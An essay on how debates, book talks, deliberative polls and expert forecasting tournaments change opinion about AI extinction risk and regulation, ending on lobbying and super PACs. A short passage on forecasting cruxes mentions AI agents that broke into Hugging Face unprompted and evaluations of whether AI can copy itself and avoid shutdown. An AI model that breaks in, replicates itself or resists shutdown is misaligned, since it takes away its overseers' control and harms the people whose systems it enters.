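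Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that this assumes the motion is false without giving a reason to think so. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, it deserves attention whatever else is going wrong. Mitchell could fairly answer that the other side had to establish that figure first, and that she had given her reasons for doubting it.

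Byrnes thinks the dispute with LeCun depends mostly on one technical question, whether LeCun's proposed design for an obedient AI would work. That makes it a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion. If the design fails, LeCun also loses his argument that good people's AIs will defeat bad people's AIs, because nobody would have a reliably good one. But four people can't settle whether an unbuilt machine would work in 40 minutes before a general audience. They also had little incentive to try, because a technical exchange that most of the audience can't follow wins few votes.

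The audience may have understood the motion differently in the two votes. According to Video Highlight, Griffiths defined existential risk, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, only after the opening statements and rebuttals. Someone who first took "existential threat" to mean roughly "very worrying" could have voted yes and then no without becoming any less worried.

Von Wendt suggests that the audience's opinion shifted because of how the speakers came across. Mitchell dismissed the danger entirely, which made LeCun look like the moderate, since he admitted that superhuman AI was possible and that careless people could make it dangerous. Von Wendt suggests that next time the worried side should pair Bengio with somebody more extreme. He calls his explanation speculative and admits that he is heavily biased, and the shift itself may not have happened.

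If opinion did move, novelty is at least as likely a cause. By June 2023 the audience had heard months of warnings from famous scientists, but fewer people had heard LeCun's case at any length. One reader who commented on von Wendt's article moved the other way, towards Bengio, because he already knew and agreed with the sceptics' points and so learned more from Bengio.

### A better count, at a less balanced event

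On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

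*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the event affected the audience's opinions. The event's speaker and moderator wrote the study themselves, and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. They are open about the study's limits, but it would be more convincing if someone else had run it.

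Kestin and Soares solved the problem that spoiled the count in Toronto. Of the 129 people who answered the survey before the event and the 113 who answered afterwards, they could match 89 who had done both, and they compared only those people's answers. In the main question, people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

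Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. How far they moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
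| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figure for experts comes from just two people, so it can't support any claim about experts in general. A drop of about this size could result from each of them moving down a single answer range. The pattern in the other rows is stronger. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. By the end, people who knew less about the subject tended to be more worried than people who knew more.

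Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. This is a weakness because someone who had just heard a striking new argument might conclude that she had known very little before.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 upward moves to 6 downward is 3,734 times more likely if upward moves are that much more common than if both directions are equally likely. But this ratio only tests the data against chance. It doesn't distinguish between people who moved because the arguments were good, because the speaker was charming, or because they felt awkward giving a low number after an hour with someone who thinks everybody will die. The survey's anonymity helps a little with the awkwardness, but a control group that heard a talk on another subject, or a critic's talk on the same one, would help more.

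The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and newcomers' confidence rose the most. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had come to see the question more clearly. That is generous, because an hour's talk is a poor reason to feel more confident about a probability on which researchers who have studied AI for decades still disagree by a factor of a hundred or so.

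The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same sentence in a 2024 survey. Some of that gap may reflect the two years in between, but most people who attend an event for a book with that title are probably worried already. The audience survey therefore shows how such people respond, and a hostile or indifferent audience could respond quite differently.

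The wording also limits the result, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70 per cent and still be fairly hopeful. Like the vote in Toronto, the survey didn't include a question about any law.

### What each format rewards

A speaker at a book talk does well by making a clear case, even when the moderator pushes back, because the moderator has no case of his own to defend. In a debate with two teams and two possible answers, speakers do well by raising doubts among audience members who hold the majority view. Other voting methods favor different strategies.

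Open to Debate, an American series formerly called Intelligence Squared US, has let voters say they are undecided. Before its 2016 debate on whether to distrust the promise of AI, 30 per cent of voters were for the motion, 41 per cent against and 29 per cent undecided, according to Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*. A side could therefore gain up to 29 points without converting a single opponent. A sensible team would explain the basics to people who know little about the subject and spend little time on committed opponents.

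Vice adds that people watching online could also vote. This allows many more people to take part than fit in a theatre, but makes the result harder to trust. An online voter may not have watched to the end, and a speaker with a million followers can send them to the poll. If the series combines online votes with those from the hall, readers also can't tell which audience changed its mind.

A debate at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus offered "uncertain" as an answer, which is especially useful in the final vote. Suppose the Toronto debate left 200 of the motion's 670 supporters unsure. With only two answers to choose from, half of them might keep their original answer and half might switch, and the organisers would report 100 converts. With an "uncertain" option, the vote would show 200 people who had started to doubt. Doubt may be the most reasonable response to hearing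 four eminent researchers contradict each other. A scoring rule that counts it as a defeat for one team encourages speakers to sound more certain than they are.

On the online show Doom Debates, the host, Liron Shapira, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, usually argues about it with one guest at a time. A long conversation with one person allows follow-up questions, which six-minute opening statements don't, and a guest can't leave hard questions to a partner who holds a different view. But Shapira has heard most of the objections before, while many guests are hearing his replies for the first time. A viewer who watches him beat twenty guests in a row may conclude that his position is strong, when he won partly because he was well rehearsed.

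The YouTube series *Surrounded* seats one debater among 20 or more opponents, who take turns and can vote each other out of the chair. The format favours quick, memorable points over careful ones, since an opponent who spends two minutes setting up an argument may lose the seat before finishing it. Neither show normally asks viewers for their opinions before and after, which leaves only views and comments to measure.

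### Do better arguments win?

Researchers have used the Intelligence Squared US votes to study what makes a side win. In 2016, Justine Zhang and colleagues analysed the transcripts of 108 debates and found that winning teams tended to take up their opponents' points as the discussion went on, while losing teams kept promoting their own. In 2017, Lu Wang and colleagues tried to predict the winners of 118 debates from the transcripts. A model that used only the style of the speakers' language was right 66 per cent of the time, and adding the content of the arguments raised this to 74 per cent.

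That is mildly encouraging for people who hope that substance matters, but both studies measure winning by the vote swing. If turnout or the size of the opening majority affects the swing, it affects their results too. In Wang's model, a strong argument is also one that tends to appear on the winning side, whether or not it is true.

In 2019 the same series staged a debate between Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and Project Debater, IBM's AI system, which argued for subsidizing preschools. Audience support for the subsidies fell from 79 to 62 per cent, so Natarajan won easily, although most of the audience still favoured them. More people said they had learned from the machine than from Natarajan, so an audience can evidently learn more from one side while moving towards the other.

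Other listeners also affect what people make of a debate. In a 2007 study, Steven Fein, George Goethals and Matthew Kugler showed people a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Viewers thought much less of Reagan's performance when the researchers had cut out the audience's reaction to his jokes. In 2010, Colin Davis and colleagues showed 150 people a live British election debate with a moving line at the bottom of the screen. The line supposedly tracked the reactions of undecided voters, but the researchers were secretly controlling it. People were more likely to think that the candidate it favoured had won, and it also affected how they said they would vote. In Toronto, people heard each other's applause throughout the evening and learned at the start that two-thirds of the hall supported the motion.

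Debates may affect the speakers as well. In a 2022 paper, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. They found that debaters came to believe more in the side they were assigned, and that an hour of argument with the other side didn't undo this. Bengio and LeCun chose their own sides, but preparing for a public debate is unlikely to have made either more open to the other's view.

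### How long do the effects last?

Researchers have studied televised election debates far more than debates about policy, and election debates seem to have little effect on votes. In a 2023 study, Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with the same people answering before and after each election. If debates helped voters decide, people interviewed just after a debate should have been more likely to vote the way they told the interviewer they would than people interviewed just before it. They found no such difference across 56 debates. Opinions on policy also changed very little during the campaigns.

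Debates seem to teach people something. A 2003 review by William Benoit, Glenn Hansen and Rebecca Verser combined earlier studies of American presidential debates and found that watching one increased knowledge of the issues. Some of the studies also found effects on voting preferences, though many of them questioned students soon after they had watched a debate. Le Pennec and Pons used a harder test by looking at how people eventually voted.

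People can think a debater won without supporting that debater's side. In August 2014, three and a half weeks before Scotland's independence referendum, Alex Salmond debated Alistair Darling on television. In a snap poll, 71 per cent of respondents said Salmond had won and 29 per cent said Darling had. Polls on independence tightened over the next two weeks, but Salmond's pro-independence side lost the referendum by 55 per cent to 45.

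These findings may not fully apply to AI. Voters have usually known the parties for years, while people at a debate on AI may be hearing the arguments for the first time. The Harvard newcomers' opinions moved about four times as far as those of people who already knew a great deal, so a debate could have more effect on opinions about a new subject than about a familiar one.

Opinions that people form in an evening can also fade quickly. Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and John Zaller found in 2013 that most of the effect of American campaign advertisements disappeared within about a week. An hour-long debate demands more thought than a 30-second advertisement, so its effect might last longer. But neither the Munk Debates nor Kestin and Soares have published a follow-up survey taken weeks or months later, so nobody knows whether the people who changed their opinions in Toronto or at Harvard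 kept their new ones.

An experiment reported by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis in 1953 gives one reason to expect that hearing both sides helps an opinion to last. They played students a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce many atomic bombs for at least five years. Some heard only the arguments for this claim, and others also heard the main objections. Both versions were persuasive at first. A week later, some of the students heard a programme that argued the opposite. It wiped out nearly all of the effect among those who had heard one side, but much less of it among those who had already heard the objections. A newcomer who leaves a book talk more worried about AI will eventually hear LeCun's reply, and her reaction may depend on how well the moderator explained it at the talk.

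## Do slower, structured formats change minds differently?

The audiences in Toronto and at Harvard had chosen to attend, and they heard the arguments for an hour or two. In the late 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin began developing a slower format, the deliberative poll, to learn what the public would think about an issue if everyone had the time and information to study it. Organisers try to recruit participants who resemble the general population, and the participants typically spend a weekend on the subject.

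Researchers have also had experts on AI risk argue with each other for weeks or months. The experts hardly changed their answers, whereas citizens in deliberative polls have often changed theirs a great deal.

### How a deliberative poll works

Organisers first survey a sample of the population and invite people from it to the event. For America in One Room, held in Dallas in 2019, NORC recruited just over 520 registered voters by sampling home addresses, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026). This method can reach people who would never sign up for an online panel. But anyone can decline, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may differ from those who aren't in ways that matching by age and education won't correct.

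Participants then read a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance, but someone still has to choose what to include. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) defend deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench* but concede that nobody can make that choice from a perfectly neutral position. A briefing on AI audits could say that auditors might catch a dangerous model, or that nobody yet knows how to test for some of the dangers. Both are true, and the space each gets could affect the result.

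Next, participants discuss the proposals in small groups, often of about ten people. On Stanford University's online platform, software runs the meeting by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet participants and stepping in if someone is rude. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Unlike the speakers in an Oxford-style debate, these experts answer the participants' questions, and nobody declares a winner.

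Finally, participants take the first survey again. A control group answers both surveys but doesn't deliberate, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants, and from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group because of something in the news. The effect of deliberation is then (62 − 50) − (54 − 50), or 8 points. The researchers couldn't make this calculation for one of the three Stanford events in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) because it had no control group.

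Opinions can change substantially. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that in Dallas, the share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 per cent after they discussed the cost. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

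These are the most striking examples, so comparing them directly with the 3-point swing in Toronto would be unfair. The results can also depend heavily on the briefing. If it had said more about child poverty and less about cost, fewer Democrats might have stopped supporting the bond. As *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out, the evidence that deliberation brings opponents closer came from people meeting face to face, whereas most deliberative polls on AI have been online.

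It is less clear how long the new opinions last. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants in the Dallas event differed from the control group in their voting intentions and actual votes about a year later, which they attributed to greater political engagement. This doesn't show that the opinions themselves lasted, because someone can follow politics more closely for a year and still return to her old view of immigration. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a larger experiment that followed people up a year later, at the midterm elections, to see whether their considered opinions had influenced their votes. Deliberative polls on AI need similar follow-ups because the technology and the news about it change quickly.

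### Colorado's law and the 2025 deliberation

In October 2025, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI law with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Participants discussed AI in work, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use AI.

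The poll was about Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, not frontier models. It was the country's first broad law of its kind and covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or insurance, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). Someone could want landlords to explain why an algorithm rejected a tenant and have no opinion on whether an AI lab should test its models for dangerous abilities. The participants' answers are poor evidence of what they would think of a frontier-model law like California's SB 53.

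The Colorado groups were also small. If 52 participants and 67 control members answered one yes-or-no question, the two groups could differ by about 18 percentage points by chance, compared with about 9 for the national groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce these margins, but a modest change among the Coloradans could still go unnoticed.

Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 and dropped the duty to actively prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Langehennig's *Why Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law with a transparency requirement*. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the federal pressure on the state, which included an executive order and a lawsuit. The considered opinions from October were therefore about a law that Colorado replaced about seven months later.

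### Companies that consult the public

Meta has sponsored several of the largest deliberative polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should treat their users. Later events covered wearable devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks for people.

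| Event | Participants | Companies involved | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Meta | How chatbots should treat users |
| Meta Community Forum, October 2024 | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Meta | What AI agents should remember and do |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal | Which tasks to give AI agents |
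| Meta forum on wearables | 550 in India and the United States | Meta | Privacy and control of devices |

In 2023, Meta chose the countries and ran the event with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, so Meta's influence is easier to see in the agenda than in the arguments. Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human, or whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. A company can use the answers to design a product. Meta would have taken a much greater risk by asking whether the government should be able to stop it from releasing a model.

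Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States, from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain, and by 4 or 5 points in Brazil and Germany. These figures are changes from participants' own earlier answers and don't subtract any change in the control group. Participants also learned criticisms of the technology. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

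At Harvard, an hour about extinction made people more worried, whereas a weekend about chatbots made people in the Meta forum more positive. Learning more about AI doesn't push everyone in one direction, and the subject of the lesson probably matters a great deal. A deliberative poll on AI in government fits this pattern too. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarizes a study by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in which people became more supportive of using AI to help decide parole, refugee placement and welfare-to-work cases after learning how it would work. (CDDRL is the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory.)

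Chang and colleagues say their results apply to the general population of each country, but self-selection makes that doubtful. YouGov recruited from panels that people had chosen to join. It interviewed 16,344 of them, and a third were interested in taking part. Of the 3,974 whom Stanford then invited, 39 per cent took part. The control group only had to complete another survey, and 74 per cent did. Some of those who completed it would presumably have skipped a whole weekend of discussion, so the two groups may not have been fully comparable by the end.

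The American participants seem to have been more familiar with chatbots than Americans in general. Nearly 60 per cent had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, but in Pew's survey that summer only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The forum's broader question and the few months between the surveys could explain some of the difference, but are unlikely to account for a threefold one. Weighting the sample by age, gender, race and education wouldn't correct this imbalance. People who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious about the proposals, so the forum probably understated how cautious Americans were. The announcement in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* emphasizes that users and non-users moved closer together, but that doesn't make up for having too few non-users in the sample.

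The later forums came closer to questions of control. In 2024, most participants wanted AI agents to be open about what they were doing and to ask for consent, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that in 2025 participants preferred to give agents low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial ones if a person had to approve the final step. Stanford REAP reports that in the wearables forum, described in Stanford CDDRL's *AI Wearables*, Indians and Americans both wanted control over their data but differed on how much oversight they wanted from governments and institutions.

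People who want to approve their AI agent's purchases might well want an off switch for a frontier model too, but nobody in these forums had to weigh that switch against the risk of falling behind China.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly also brings randomly selected people together, but it usually asks them to write recommendations rather than answer a survey twice. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations on how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 people for three weekends to discuss AI's place in the European Union.

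Few assemblies have dealt with the most advanced AI systems. One exception was a panel of 11 members of the public that the campaign group Connected by Data convened in Britain in November 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. The panel heard from experts over several days, and its recommendations included a global body to govern AI. The group was too small to represent the country, though it can show what sort of questions newcomers ask.

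In another project that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Participants had far more direct influence over a model than most people in deliberative projects do, but they voted on short statements online without discussing them in groups.

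California planned a larger exercise for June 2026, in which a randomly selected, representative group would discuss AI's effects on the economy by video. Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) lists choices the group could face, such as whether to tax the AI industry or protect the state's lead. Participants would have to weigh a tradeoff, as in the Colorado deliberation, but job losses are a more familiar problem than losing control of a model.

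Organisers can cut costs by putting the briefing inside an ordinary survey. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* did this in 2025 with 1,202 adults, who read arguments that experts on each side had reviewed. The Fulcrum's *Artificial intelligence regulation* reports that in a survey of the same type, majorities found many of the arguments against regulation convincing, but large majorities in both parties still wanted regulation.

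A poll that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote with an opponent of SB 1047 suggests how much a short exchange of arguments can matter. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports that 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. After reading both sides' arguments, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. The two questions differ slightly, but the lead seems to have shrunk from 37 points to 26. Unlike participants in a deliberation, the respondents couldn't question experts.

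### Whose opinion should count?

Suppose 80 per cent of the public supports yearly audits of frontier models, but support among people in a structured deliberation falls to 60 per cent once they learn the cost. Supporters of audits would quote the 80 per cent figure, while opponents would quote the 60 per cent figure.

The case for the second number is that it rests on reasons. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the underlying principle that a collective decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning behind it, not just because it adds up people's preferences. If Converse was right that many answers to pollsters are close to random, a poll of people who have never thought about audits deserves less weight than its precise percentages suggest.

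But the 80 per cent are the people who vote, and they neither chose the deliberators nor heard the discussion that changed the deliberators' minds. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that wide participation, serious deliberation and political equality often conflict. Some people also have less free time than others. A parent with two jobs, for example, may be the least able to attend a weekend of deliberation, even when they have the most to lose from the decision it informs.

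*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that even an imperfect sample of the public looks more democratic than the current arrangement, in which small groups inside companies write many of the rules for AI behind closed doors. Siu helps run the Stanford laboratory, so she has an interest in more deliberative polls, but her argument doesn't depend on her position.

For a legislator, the ordinary poll is the better guide to how voters feel today, and the deliberative poll is better for judging whether support would survive a fair public argument, though real campaigns are rarely as fair as a Stanford briefing.

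### Experts who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts could persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. Because the long-range forecasts couldn't be scored until 2100, participants earned points on those questions for predicting the other participants' answers.

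The median AI expert finished with a 3 per cent estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster finished with 0.38 per cent. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who reported the results in 2023, found that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About four in ten had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a serious danger. The two groups may therefore have started with different friends and reading as well as different training.

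A second project, an adversarial collaboration that the institute ran in the spring of 2023, focused on AI and looked for cruxes. For eight weeks, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, wrote and talked to each other. The worried participants were all experts on AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover.

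| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

One or two people changing their answers could have caused the median to drop from 25 to 20 per cent, because the median of 11 answers is the sixth highest. The worried group still thought the danger was more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

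The bottom row shows how much of the disagreement is about timing and what counts as a disaster. That row includes major falls in population and very low well-being, as well as extinction. The sceptics thought AI might well go badly for humanity eventually, but they didn't expect it to cause extinction this century.

To find cruxes, participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. A good crux is a question whose answer would change people's estimates and could realistically go either way. If an AI killed a million people next year, sceptics would be alarmed, but asking about it won't bring the two sides closer if hardly anyone expects it to happen.

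One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20. The attack on Hugging Face bears on this question because nobody had asked the agents to break in, although surviving for weeks while engineers try to shut them down would be a harder test.

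### Why the gap stayed open

Misunderstanding is the most hopeful explanation, because more discussion would resolve it. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, who published the collaboration's results in 2024, doubted it was the main one. Participants had spent weeks on the arguments and seemed to understand the other side. The two groups also largely agreed about what would happen in the next few years, so few events before 2030 could distinguish between their views. Both groups even thought very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of around 90 per cent.

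The sceptics and the worried group disagreed more about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, because people are numerous, spread out and quick to respond to threats. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous by default, and wanted evidence that it would be safe.

These starting points can lead two careful people to very different estimates. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five separate things to go wrong, each with a 25 per cent chance given the ones before. Her estimate is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent. A worried colleague thinks that disaster is the default and that only two safeguards could prevent it, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, so his estimate is 0.5², or 25 per cent. If the first of the sceptic's five things then happens, her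 estimate rises only to 0.4 per cent, and she seems to her colleague to have ignored the evidence even though she has taken it fully into account.

That fits the causal disagreements Koçak and colleagues found in podcasts, but it also suggests why resolving one premise might not settle much.

The choice of participants also made agreement less likely. The institute picked people because their views were far apart, and someone with a firm, extreme view is hard to persuade. Experts have also heard most of the arguments before. In Zaller's terms, they already hold so many considerations that a new one hardly changes the average. At Harvard, too, newcomers changed their views the most, and most participants in a deliberative poll are newcomers.

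### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked for forecasts that could be checked within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed these in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts had put it at 8.6 per cent.

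The superforecasters and experts made similar mistakes about standard tests of language models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine, the superforecasters had put the chance of the result that models reached by mid-2025 at 7 per cent, and the experts at 25 per cent.

The institute's review found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects it could check, and that good short-term forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than bad ones. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the experts must also be right about extinction. The sceptics in the later collaboration already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress removes only part of their case. It does weaken the case of anyone who was calm mainly because they thought such systems were decades away.

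### Discussing policy with a language model

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a chatbot, which costs almost nothing, moves opinion in the same direction as an expensive weekend of deliberation with strangers and a panel of experts. They recruited 4,088 Americans from Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned each of them one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, among them America in One Room and the 2023 Meta forum, so the researchers already knew how deliberation had changed opinion on each.

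Three-quarters of the participants discussed their policy topic with the model. The others talked to it about travel, to test whether using a chatbot was enough to change people's answers. The discussions lasted 10 minutes on average, and 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said their views had changed.

On proposals where deliberators had become more supportive, people who talked to a model tended to become more supportive too. The pattern held for the American political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but didn't appear among people who talked about travel. The researchers registered the analysis in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it for its result. The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how closely the two sets of changes match.

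Answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the political questions and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. These figures overstate how much the models persuaded people, because they count moves in either direction and so include people who would have answered slightly differently the second time anyway.

Hewitt and colleagues take the match as a sign that the models' influence was broadly good, because deliberative polls expose people to balanced information and opposing views. That conclusion is less certain than the match itself, because the people who write briefings and the people who write the texts that models learn from may share the same education and blind spots. The two methods could then agree even where both mislead. The researchers also warn that similar results don't prove that the same process produced them.

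In the original deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but after conversations with a model it didn't shrink at all. One possible reason is that a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear, while a stranger from the other party usually won't, but the study couldn't test that. Another possible reason is that talking with the stranger reminds people that those who disagree with them can be reasonable.

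None of the 65 proposals was about regulating frontier models, a subject in which the chatbot's maker would have a stake. Hewitt and colleagues say it would be especially concerning if results differed from those of deliberative polls in a way that benefited a model's maker. To look for such a difference on frontier AI regulation, researchers would first need to hold a deliberative poll on it.

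## How does opinion reach lawmakers, and what do money and elections change?

By the end of 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier models, although polls found that most Americans wanted binding safeguards. Gaps like this are common. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with 39 policies in the US states and found that policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got a lot of public attention.

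Legislators may also misjudge what their voters want. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a tax rebate and gave the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives. Those who saw the results were more likely to vote the way their district wanted. Most AI polls are national, so a member of Congress can easily assume her own voters are different.

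### How a popular law can fail

Disagreement over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law, can block a law that most legislators want in some form. Suppose 45 senators want federal safety rules only if states may go further, 30 want them only if states may not, and 25 want no law at all. Then 75 senators would support some version of federal rules, but neither version would get the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, which can delay a vote indefinitely.

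Both sides can also accept a stalemate. A slow Congress suits those in the industry who oppose strict rules, while a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and its allies, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2026, so their leaders could stop a bill by keeping it from a floor vote. A Republican senator who backed mandatory testing risked a quarrel with Trump, and few of her voters would have punished her for ignoring the issue.

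Lobbyists find it easier to block a policy change than to win one. For a 2009 book, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side won only slightly more often, largely because policy usually didn't change. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. The companies didn't all want the same thing, which makes a stalemate more likely.

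The Senate's 60-vote hurdle will remain after the midterms. Democrats will control at least 55 seats from January 2027, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*. They may need five Republicans to pass an AI law and twelve to override a veto. The hurdle also makes it harder for Congress to preempt state laws. In 2025, the moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority.

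### How much do voters care?

AI quickly became more important to the public in 2026, but from a low base. Rogelberg reported in June that in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any of the other 38 issues but still ranked 29th. In November's exit polling, by contrast, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

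AI may well have climbed the list after the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of September, but we can't tell from these figures how far. People who rank issues have to choose between them, while people who consider one issue at a time can call ten of them major. The exit poll question also included data centres, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity bills. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that same day. A legislator can learn very little from those votes about whether to require audits of frontier models.

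Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. In March, 57 per cent of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions differed, and an exit poll leaves out everyone who didn't vote, so the gap of about 10 points may not reflect a real rise. Both questions measured the direction of opinion, not how many people would choose a candidate because of AI.

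### Two networks with opposite aims

Money can make politicians pay attention to an issue that most of their voters rank low. In 2026, two opposing networks of super PACs tried to do this with AI regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
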